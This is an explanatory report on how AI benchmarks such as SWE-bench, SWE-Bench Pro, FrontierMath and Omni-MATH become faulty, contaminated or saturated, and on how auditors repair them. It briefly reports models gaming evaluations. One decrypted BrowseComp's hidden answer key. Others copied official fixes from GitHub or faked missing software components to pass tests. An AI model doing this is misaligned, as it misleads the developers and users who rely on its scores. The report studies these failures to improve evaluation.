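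Questions collected in this way are new and, at first, hard. But they can leak like any others once they are public, so the method protects against contamination only while new rounds continue. Each round needs many people, and they need more skill as models improve. The questions also reflect the weaknesses of the model that people were trying to beat. The same bias makes Humanity's Last Exam unfair to the six models used to select its questions.

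### Secret questions

Keeping a test secret blocks most of the routes described above. A web crawler can't collect questions that aren't online, people can't discuss them, and a model can't look them up. The remaining risks come mainly from the people and companies that handle the test.

Hiding only the answers gives much weaker protection. BrowseComp's designers encrypted its answers, but the key was in publicly available code. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test, found the key and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

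Secrecy also doesn't make questions harder, so private tests can saturate just as public ones do. A model that has learned school arithmetic will score close to 100% on a secret arithmetic test. Zhang and colleagues planned for this by promising to publish GSM1k once three independently developed open models had reached 95%, or in June 2025 if that came first.

The main drawback of secret questions is that outsiders can't check them. Epoch AI's mathematics test FrontierMath is mostly private. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Most of the mathematicians who might have caught those errors earlier couldn't see the problems.

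### Who can check a test that nobody may see?

An AI developer may have access to secret test questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. In the original version of Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself.

If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do better on the 28 problems OpenAI had than on the 20 it couldn't see. Across its two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 (11%) and five of the 20 (25%). This difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the model had learned the solutions.

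The check would miss subtler advantages. A company with access to a test could see which kinds of problem its models fail and write similar exercises to train them on, or choose between training methods by comparing the test scores they produce. If those exercises helped as much with unseen problems as the near-copies of MuSR did, scores would rise on both parts of the test, and the gap between the parts would not show the advantage. There is no evidence here that OpenAI did this, but a rival without access couldn't have.

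The owner of a test can let outsiders check some of it. Epoch AI has published 12 FrontierMath problems and records of models' attempts at them. Readers can use these to understand how the test works, but not to check whether the hundreds of private problems are correct. To have those checked, the owner could let an independent group examine the full set under a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else would still have to trust that group, and each extra reader makes a leak a little more likely.

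Reserve questions can help detect such a leak. If GSM1k had got into training data through the companies that ran it, models should have done better on it than on the reserve questions that Zhang and colleagues never sent out. However, they held back only a small number, which may be too few to show a difference.

Designers can keep a test secret while it is in use and publish it after a fixed time, so that anyone can then look for wrong answers and rerun the models that are still available. However, people may rely on a faulty score for a year or more before anyone outside can discover the fault, and the designers need a new set of secret questions ready when the old one is published.

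## Why did successive versions of the SWE-bench coding test lose support?

SWE-bench measures how well a model can resolve reported problems in real software. Most people use its public tasks, which anyone can check. Each major version has turned out to have serious faults. OpenAI helped make the second version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a successor from Scale AI. By July, OpenAI had withdrawn that recommendation.

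### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

Programmers use the website GitHub to store and discuss code. A user who finds a problem in a project posts a description of it, called an issue. Someone who has fixed the problem submits a pull request, which contains the changed code and often new tests. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge it.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests and kept only the pull requests for which at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

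A model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The harness then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of these failed before the original fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check whether the patch has broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

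The method produces realistic tasks with little effort, but it uses tests that programmers wrote to confirm that one particular fix worked. Because the programmers already knew what that fix looked like, their tests can depend on details that the issue never mentions.

### The first repair

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn in which a user reports that a setting called `copy` has no effect. A model could reasonably respond by making the setting work. But the maintainers had decided to phase it out, and the hidden test requires a warning in the exact words they agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

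To find tasks with clear issues and fair tests, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, chosen at random. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Overall, OpenAI discarded 68.3% and chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

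GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on Verified, partly because Verified has a smaller share of long tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that many of the discarded tasks were close to impossible.

This strict screening gave people good reason to trust the remaining tasks. Epoch AI was confident that only 5 to 10% of them were faulty, mainly because three people had checked each one. But OpenAI warned at the launch that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

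### The audit of Verified

Progress on Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 tasks.

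The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the model must change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types of variables. The hidden tests load a helper function by the name the original programmer gave it, `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the task description. A model that solves the problem but calls its function something else gets no credit.

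In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one task came from a pull request that fixed three separate problems with a function in the mathematics library SymPy. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

The 59.4% is the faulty share of the tasks OpenAI picked, which were ones that o3 struggled with, and not of Verified as a whole. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. Impossible tasks are much more common in such a sample than among tasks that a model reliably solves.

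The audit could easily have missed the opposite fault, a test so weak that it accepts wrong solutions, because models tend to pass such tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a study, SWE-ABS, that looked for weak tests in Verified. Its stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 systems.

A patch can also pass the tests and still be unacceptable to the maintainers who run a project. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches written by systems from mid-2024 to late 2025, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on the models' abilities, because the models had no chance to revise their patches after criticism, as a human programmer would.

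If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, a model working only from the issue and the code could score at most 83.6%. The best score was 80.9%, which would have left almost no room for improvement. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so the company suspected that the model remembered the answers.

### What three companies' models remembered

One of those 31 tasks comes from the web framework Django. Its tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an option with that name in about version 4.1, and concluded that the hidden tests would check for new behaviour. Contamination is especially helpful on a task like this, because a model that has memorized the project's later history can supply a detail that an uncontaminated solver would have to guess.

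OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material from SWE-bench Verified. For every task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the official fix and the tests, and had it question each model over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each model revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't disclosed too much itself.

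The published examples vary in strength. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the exact line numbers. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The hint makes it easy to guess that the fix checks for a missing username, but GPT-5.2 also identified a check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention.

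Claude's example is weaker evidence that the model had seen the solution. Claude recited a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, word for word. But the fix removed those lines, so Claude could have learned them from any copy of the library from before the fix, without seeing the solution.

Together, the examples are good evidence that models from more than one company had trained on material from the test. Even a developer that removed every copy of SWE-bench from its data would find this hard to avoid, because a merged fix becomes part of the project's public code. OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the probes can't establish it because they don't show how many tasks each model remembered or how many points it gained as a result.

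### The move to SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI had released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 with these problems in mind. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. They published 731, kept 858 private, and drew the other 276 from the private code of startups. The published tasks come from projects with "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this legal risk to discourage companies from training commercial models on the code.

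The tasks are also larger. The official fixes change an average of 107 lines in about four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench.

To keep strict tests from rejecting good solutions, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests look for. If a test checks for a particular error message, the requirements include it. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

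OpenAI probed models for contamination and found fewer and milder signs of it in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The company began reporting Pro scores and asked other developers to do the same.

The best score on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but better models explain only part of the rise. The 23.3% matches an early result for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per attempt. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% in Deng and colleagues' main results, which list no spending limit. Measured from 41.8%, the rise is 38.5 points instead of 57.

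Scores also depended on the harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% with only a plain command line and 50.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

Some models also found the official fix instead of writing their own. The test's software could give them access to a project's later history or let them download the finished code from GitHub. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model had copied official solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those. The other 114 account for about 16 percentage points of its score on the 731-task test.

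Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June 2026 because of such copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the switch raised the score of Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, which put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The change could have affected which of the two a company chose.

### The audit of Pro

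OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's second audit, in July 2026, which started with all 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

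The reviewers found four main types of fault:

- tests that insist on details the instructions don't give
- instructions that leave out something the tests require and that nobody could reasonably infer
- tests that check too little, so incomplete work passes
- instructions that point the model towards the wrong behaviour

For example, one description called for a single space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

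From the two reviews, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it retracted its recommendation. Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, this is a share of the whole benchmark. The estimate is still uncertain because nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as closely as the flagged ones, so the filter may have missed some faults. The engineers could also consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion, so their agreement that most of the flagged tasks were broken is not entirely independent evidence.

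### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means the model solved about 587. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 were broken, as the engineers counted, it must have passed at least 105.

This is possible because models can still pass some broken tasks. Some have tests that check too little, so half-finished work can pass. The agent review classified 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) this way, and the engineers classified 9.4% (about 69 tasks) this way. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agent review's count, or at least 36 by the engineers' count.

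A model could pass some of those by copying the original fix or by remembering it, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done with `edit_only`. It could also guess the name, since a model that has read a lot of Python might well choose `get_annotation` for a function that gets a type annotation.

Weak tests raise scores and strict tests lower them, so the two errors can cancel out and leave a score about right by accident. The score is still unreliable for comparing models, because a model that remembers more or guesses the conventions better can beat one that writes better code.

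### An independent audit

Aggarwal and Hu, of Purdue University, looked only for strict tests. They gave two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the instructions and tests for each task, and asked whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write after seeing only the instructions. They flagged a task when both models answered no.

The judges first assessed 206 tasks that earlier reviews or results had shown to be either too strict or fine. They flagged 89% of the strict tasks and 4% of the others. They then flagged 23% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The Pro figure is higher than OpenAI's estimate of 30% even though it leaves out weak tests, so that estimate may be too low for all faults combined.

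The top 30 systems on Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. The gap could exist only because the judges tend to flag hard tasks. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Counting those patches as correct would raise each system's score by about 7 to 12 points.

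Some of those patches may have been wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches pass. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. The gap between 29% and 61% is fairly strong evidence that many of the rejected patches were correct. The 4% rate of false flags is less certain, because it comes from tasks that at least 90% of the top systems had solved, and the judges may make more mistakes on harder tasks.

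### Scale AI's repair

Scale AI in effect responded by repairing the benchmark. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026, Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours checking possible faults. They repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

Those 480 tasks had not necessarily all been giving wrong results. For 223, the only task-specific change was to the files that run the grading, for example to make them run the relevant tests instead of the project's whole collection. But 141 had tests that required something the instructions didn't state, which supports OpenAI's main criticism.

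The team added missing information to the instructions and almost never changed a hidden test. An engineer who hadn't seen the original task then tried to solve it from the new text, and the team kept that text only if the solution passed. They also blocked internet access and graded every patch on a clean copy of the project, because some models had faked missing software components to get past the tests.

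On the repaired tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing only four of 642, so broken tasks had probably caused many of the best models' failures on Pro. Some of the gain may have other causes, since Opus 5 is a newer model, the repaired instructions give more help, and models may remember fixes that were public before their training. Either way, the repaired test leaves very little room to measure further improvement. Even a subset of 51 hard tasks can't separate the best four systems, but scores on it range from 52.9% to 98.0% across all 11, so it still helps people choose among cheaper models.

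The original SWE-bench team's website describes Verified as a human-validated set "for reliable evaluation of coding agents and language models". That description doesn't address the faults OpenAI found.

### What developers report in late 2026

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a model for scientific work, still used SWE-Bench Pro, but only after the model's developers had changed the test's software so that models couldn't read the fixes in the project's history. OpenAI has moved to other tests. Its September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, features Terminal-Bench 4.0. In November, the company reported FrontierCode 2.0 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored within half a point of each other, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

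Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode deal with unstated requirements in opposite ways. A Terminal-Bench task can spell out what the hidden tests will check. In one task, the model must write a faster version of a program that compares networks. The instructions list the kinds of input that the tests cover and require the new version to run at least 5,000 times faster. A model can't fail such a task because of a secret requirement, but the task doesn't show whether the model can work from the short, vague requests that real users make.

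FrontierCode tests whether maintainers would accept a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which Cognition released in June 2026 with 150 tasks. More than 20 maintainers of well-known projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They also set "blockers", faults that would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other criteria it meets, such as readable code.

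The designers tried to avoid the faults of SWE-bench. Each task's author tried to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, to expose weak tests, and wrote a valid solution unlike the official one, to expose overly strict tests. On some tasks, a language model adjusts the tests to fit the names a solution uses, so a patch like the ones pylint's tests rejected could pass. But the model might adjust a test so much that a wrong solution passes.

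Cognition reports an error rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro. Its announcement describes this as the rate of wrong solutions accepted in one place and the rate of all grading mistakes in another, so it is unclear which of the two is 81% lower.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the FrontierCode test, released in October, whose official solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. In 80% of the tasks, the official solution differs from the one the project merged, so remembering the merged fix should help less than it did on SWE-bench.

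Version 2.0 also puts more weight on unstated requirements. If a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, a model may have to fix both. This closely resembles the fault in the SymPy task, where the tests covered problems that the description left out. But in Version 2.0 a maintainer has decided that a good programmer would notice the second bug, whereas SWE-bench inherited its hidden requirements by accident.

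Some of these decisions are debatable. In one task from the first version, a model has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocker because the lines could end up in different places if somebody later changed the function. A strict maintainer might well refuse such a patch, but others would merge it. The score therefore measures how well models meet the standards of these particular maintainers.

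Other new benchmarks don't use inherited tests. One is *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), which the software company Replit uses to choose models for its platform. Models build 17 web products through 241 successive requests, and an AI agent then tries out each finished product in a browser. The agent judges only what a user would see, so function names don't affect the result. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the 544 test plans, but at most 65% of their finished products worked completely.

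Some outside evidence suggests that purpose-written tests are sounder. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model, followed by human review, to rate the tests in three benchmarks. It kept 110 of the 113 tasks in the purpose-written DeepSWE, but only 461 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro. But it also kept 278 of the 300 in SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses real GitHub issues, so inherited tests can apparently be good enough if people select them carefully.

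Only Cognition can run a similar check on FrontierCode, because it keeps the tasks private. If scores level off at 60%, outsiders won't know whether the models or the grading criteria are responsible. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Cognition could publish most of this without releasing the tasks, but disclosing the hidden requirements would be harder because a developer could train a model to meet them.

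## When should a faulty benchmark be repaired, and when retired?

OpenAI abandoned SWE-Bench Pro because of its faults, while Scale AI repaired it. Most of the faults had been there since its release, but they did little harm while models also failed most of the sound tasks.

Suppose a test has 100 items, and 10 of them have a wrong answer in the key. Someone who solved every item correctly would score 90%, which is the test's effective ceiling (OpenAI calls it a noise ceiling). A weak model that solves 27 of the 90 sound items fails 73 items in all, only 10 of them because of the key. A strong model that solves 86 of the sound items fails 14, including the same 10, so anyone who studies its failures to find out what it can't do will mostly be studying mistakes in the key.

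A model can still score above the effective ceiling, as happened on SWE-Bench Pro. One way is to make the same mistakes as the answer key's author.

### The FrontierMath audit

Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but many still had errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). It assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative, and concluded that another 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time.

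*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位), reports that OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then began its own audit, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians reviewed. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right.

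The final count was higher. In version 2, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Errors that common could account for all the problems that had seemed out of reach in October, including the 20% that Epoch AI had attributed to difficulty.

In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had been impossible to solve as written, the highest possible score would have been 62%. The actual maximum may have been higher, because a solver can sometimes reach the expected answer despite an error in the problem.

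Scores rose after the errors were removed. GPT-5.4 Pro went from 38% on the old Tier 4 (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*) to 58.5% on the new one (The Aggregate Digest, 2026). GPT-5.5 rose from 35% to 73%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the rankings as similar and all scores as higher.

Those two models did swap places, though. On the private problems, GPT-5.4 Pro went from 18 of 48 to 24 of 41, and GPT-5.5 from 17 of 48 to 30 of 41. GPT-5.4 Pro's original lead of one problem was not good evidence that it was better. The corrections can't explain all of GPT-5.5's rise, because it solved 13 more problems than before and Epoch AI had corrected only 12. At least one of the extra solutions must have come from chance or from a difference in how the model was run.

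Faults can also spoil a check for contamination. On the old Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of those that it didn't. If more of the faulty problems were in the first group, they could have lowered that score enough to hide an advantage from access.

### Three months from repair to saturation

On the day version 2 came out, Claude Fable 5 already scored 88% on Tier 4. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, or 40 of the 41 private problems. The best score at Tier 4's launch in July 2025 had been about 5%. 量子位 reports that Astra also solved the one problem no model had solved before, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

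Every problem had now been solved at least once, though no model had solved them all in one run. The answers are hard to guess, so if a model has reached the answer in the key, the key is probably right. Astra's remaining failure is therefore more likely to be a real mistake than a failure before the repair would have been.

Tier 4 could still distinguish between some leading models in September. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% and solved ten fewer problems than Astra, a gap too large to attribute to luck. Claude Fable 5.1 solved only four fewer than Astra, which could be luck. The tier's main limitation was that it was no longer useful for measuring progress beyond Astra, because a better model could solve only one more problem.

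The repair therefore let Epoch AI use the benchmark to test the strongest models for about three more months. The repair also had value because the old scores were misleading people about what models could do.

On the old version, Astra might have levelled off at around 60%, and many people would have concluded that AI had stopped improving at research mathematics.

### When the judge makes the mistakes

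Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 problems from mathematical Olympiads and similar contests. A judge model checks each answer against the key. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), a mathematician went through every problem twice, edited 14.6% of them, and set aside 247 that the judge couldn't grade properly, such as those that required a proof or were missing their diagram.

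The team then gave the other 4,181 problems to five models. Omni-Judge, a small model trained for this test, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini both graded the same answers.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

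Gemini 3 Pro moves from third place to first when a different judge grades the answers. Two mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the checked cases where both the problem and the answer key were sound. In one case it rejected the answer (3 + √93)/6 because the key had 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number.

GPT-5's total hardly changed, even though the judges disagreed on 8% of its answers. Based on the totals, Omni-Judge failed about 190 answers that the other judge passed and passed about 150 that the other judge failed, so its mistakes mostly cancelled out. A tester who compared only the totals would have thought the two judges were almost equally good.

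A judge that has the correct answer can grade a response without solving the problem, but it must still recognise the answer when it is written in another form, which can be hard. For one problem, the answer key gave a sum and GPT-5 gave a short formula for it. Two mathematicians used several language models to help confirm that the sum and the formula were equal. The gap between the judges' scores for Gemini 3 Pro was 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12 points on the hardest quarter.

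Suppose a judge wrongly fails 10% of correct answers and wrongly passes 10% of incorrect ones. A perfect model would score only 90%. Two models that answer 90% and 80% of questions correctly would score 82% and 74%, so the gap between them would shrink from 10 points to 8. If the judge makes more errors on one model's style of answer, it can reverse their order.

Upgrading the judge fixes some of this but makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini adds 6.5 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score and nothing to Kimi's. If a benchmark's owner made that switch between two model releases, the newer model could seem better only because the grading had changed. The owner can avoid this by saving every model's answers and regrading them all with the new judge.

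A better judge can also enforce a wrong answer key more strictly. One problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only four pairs, but GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family that includes, for example, 9 and 2, since 17 divides 85. As judge, GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to trust the key and marked this answer wrong, while Omni-Judge marked it correct, but for bad reasons.

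Neither judge handled unsolvable problems well. GPT-5 flagged 28 problems as unsolvable because their diagrams were missing. The judge GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. A guess would have had some chance of earning a point, so the grading favored guessing over reporting that a problem couldn't be solved.

Ballon and colleagues recommend keeping the judge clearly more capable than the models it grades or, where that isn't possible, using several judges on contested answers. Several judges won't help if they all make the same mistake, as these two did with the missing diagrams.

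### Humanity's Last Exam

Low scores can make a faulty test look like a hard one. In OpenAI's September results, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, below three Claude models that scored 63.6 to 65.0%. Yet Astra had nearly perfect scores on research mathematics. The exam may cover obscure facts that the Claude models know better, or some of its answers may be wrong and the Claude models happen to match more of them. The scores aren't enough to tell. They show only that models can get credit on at least 65% of the questions, so many questions could still be faulty.

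HLE-Diamond, the exam's cleaned-up successor, is much smaller than the original, whereas Epoch AI kept 338 of FrontierMath's 350 problems when it repaired that benchmark. For a model that scores 60%, cutting 2,500 questions to 1,000 raises the standard error only from 1.0 to 1.5 points. That small loss of precision is worth accepting if the remaining questions are much sounder.

The greater risk is that cleaning changes the mix of questions. Reviewers can confirm answers to easy questions more readily than answers to hard ones, so the confirmed set may be easier than the original. FrontierMath's repair had a milder version of this problem, with Epoch AI removing 14% of the problems in Tier 4 but less than 2% of those in the easier tiers.

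### The bias of auditing only failures

Auditing only the items that a strong model fails can raise its score but never lower it. The audit restores credit for correct answers that the grader rejected, but it doesn't catch wrong answers that the grader accepted.

Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 items. Reviewers check its 100 failures and find that 40 of the answers were right, so they raise its score from 80% to 88%. They then check 100 of the passes, chosen at random, and find that four were wrong. That suggests about 16 wrong answers among all 400 passes, which would lower the score to about 85%, so checking only the failures overstated it by about 3 points. The estimate is rough, because four errors in a sample of 100 are consistent with anything from about 6 to 39 among the 400.

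Other ways of choosing items to check have similar blind spots. If Ballon and colleagues had looked for faults only where their judges disagreed, they would have found just one of the 28 replies about missing diagrams. A model that audits a test will tend to notice a wrong answer key when its own answer is right, and to miss one when it makes the same mistake as the question's author. GPT-5.5, which helped audit FrontierMath, gained 13 problems, while GPT-5.4 Pro gained six. This is weak evidence of such a bias, because mathematicians reviewed the flags and the two models may differ in ability.

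Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page records a smaller compromise from January 2026. After correcting the wording of one problem, Epoch AI reran only the models that had scored above 10%. Skipping the weaker models saved money, and they would probably have failed the problem anyway, but it meant that only the stronger models had a chance to raise their scores.

A fairer audit could work like this:

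1. Before looking at any results, the auditors write down what counts as a fault, including faults that let wrong answers pass.
2. They draw random samples from both the passes and the failures of several models, and record what share of each group they sampled.
3. Reviewers solve each item, or at least judge whether it is clear, before they see the key, the models' answers or the grades.
4. The auditors use the sampling shares to estimate how many wrong passes and wrong failures there are in the whole test.
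5. If there are too many, reviewers check every item, and the owner applies each correction to every model.

Updating scores after a repair takes more work for some faults than others. If only the key or grader was wrong, the owner can regrade saved answers. If the wording was wrong, the owner has to rerun the models, because they answered a different question. In January, Epoch AI regraded old answers to one problem, which gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and reran models on another problem whose wording had been wrong.

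### Version numbers, changelogs and health scores

Epoch AI's records for the old Tier 4 are a good example for other benchmarks because they cover the harness as well as the problems. In November 2025, after more models began to run out of tokens, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold and changed the version number to 1.1.0. It reran only some recent, strong models, so a reader comparing one of these with an older model needs to know that the two had different limits.

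The records also include failures unrelated to mathematics. xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, but 8 of its 48 attempts ran into connection errors, which generally counted as wrong answers.

The version numbers are less helpful because they don't show which changes affect scores. Version 1.1.3 only updated some software, while version 1.1.4 corrected two problems and gave GPT-5.2 Pro credit for both, which is worth about 4 points. It would be clearer to change the first number whenever old and new scores stop being comparable, and the last number only for changes that shouldn't affect scores. A change of judge would then always require a new first number.

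Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, propose a score for deciding which tests to keep. They collected results on 158 benchmarks from the reports of 117 models, and combined three measures with roughly equal weights:

- how well a benchmark separates models
- how much room it leaves for higher scores, now and on a 30-day projection
- how widely capable models' developers report it

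Benchmarks that score low on the index, such as GSM8K at 0.22, become basic checks instead of measures of progress. To test the index, Zhu and colleagues compared seven benchmarks that people already considered saturated, which averaged 0.23, with a group still in active use, which averaged 0.61. This shows that the index matches current opinion, but not that it would reveal where that opinion is wrong.

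None of the three measures detects faulty items, and errors can even raise a benchmark's index. Suppose every model scores about 60% on a test because a third of its items are impossible. Repairing them would raise the scores to about 90% and cut the room for improvement from 40 points to 10. Other things being equal, the index would fall by about 0.11, though it would fall less if the repair also widened the gaps between models' scores. Humanity's Last Exam has the highest index of the 158 benchmarks, 0.68, partly because models score low on it. The third measure also favours tests that are already popular, and a wrong answer key does more harm in a popular test than in an obscure one.

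The index could still help identify tests that no longer separate models. A benchmark's owner would need to combine it with an audit, and not count scores above the effective ceiling as room for improvement.

### Which faults are worth repairing?

Wrong answer keys, broken graders and judges that are too weak are almost always worth repairing if people still cite the scores, because the owner can usually regrade saved answers. Unclear wording takes more work to fix, since models have to be run again, but the underlying problem may still be good.

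Corrections don't help with leaked items, so the owner should replace them or stop using them to compare models that may have seen them. One Omni-MATH problem that has probably leaked asks for the smallest positive whole number that doesn't appear in any problem from a particular contest. GPT-5 correctly answered 22, but nobody could work that out without seeing the contest papers.

A test may also need replacing if its format lets models avoid the work it is meant to measure. FrontierMath checks only the final answer. According to 量子位, Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Even an error-free answer key can't distinguish these approaches when both give the right answer. To distinguish them, Epoch AI would need to grade the reasoning or ask for a proof, as it does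 in FrontierMath Erdős, a newer test described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*.

A saturated benchmark should be retired, but faulty items can hide saturation. Before paying for a full repair, the owner can check a random sample of items and measure how well leading models do on the sound ones. If the models solve about half of these, a repaired benchmark could be useful for some time. If they solve 95%, the owner should correct the published scores and spend the rest of the repair budget on a new benchmark. By this standard, Scale AI's repair of SWE-Bench Pro came late, since Claude Opus 5 then solved nearly every task.

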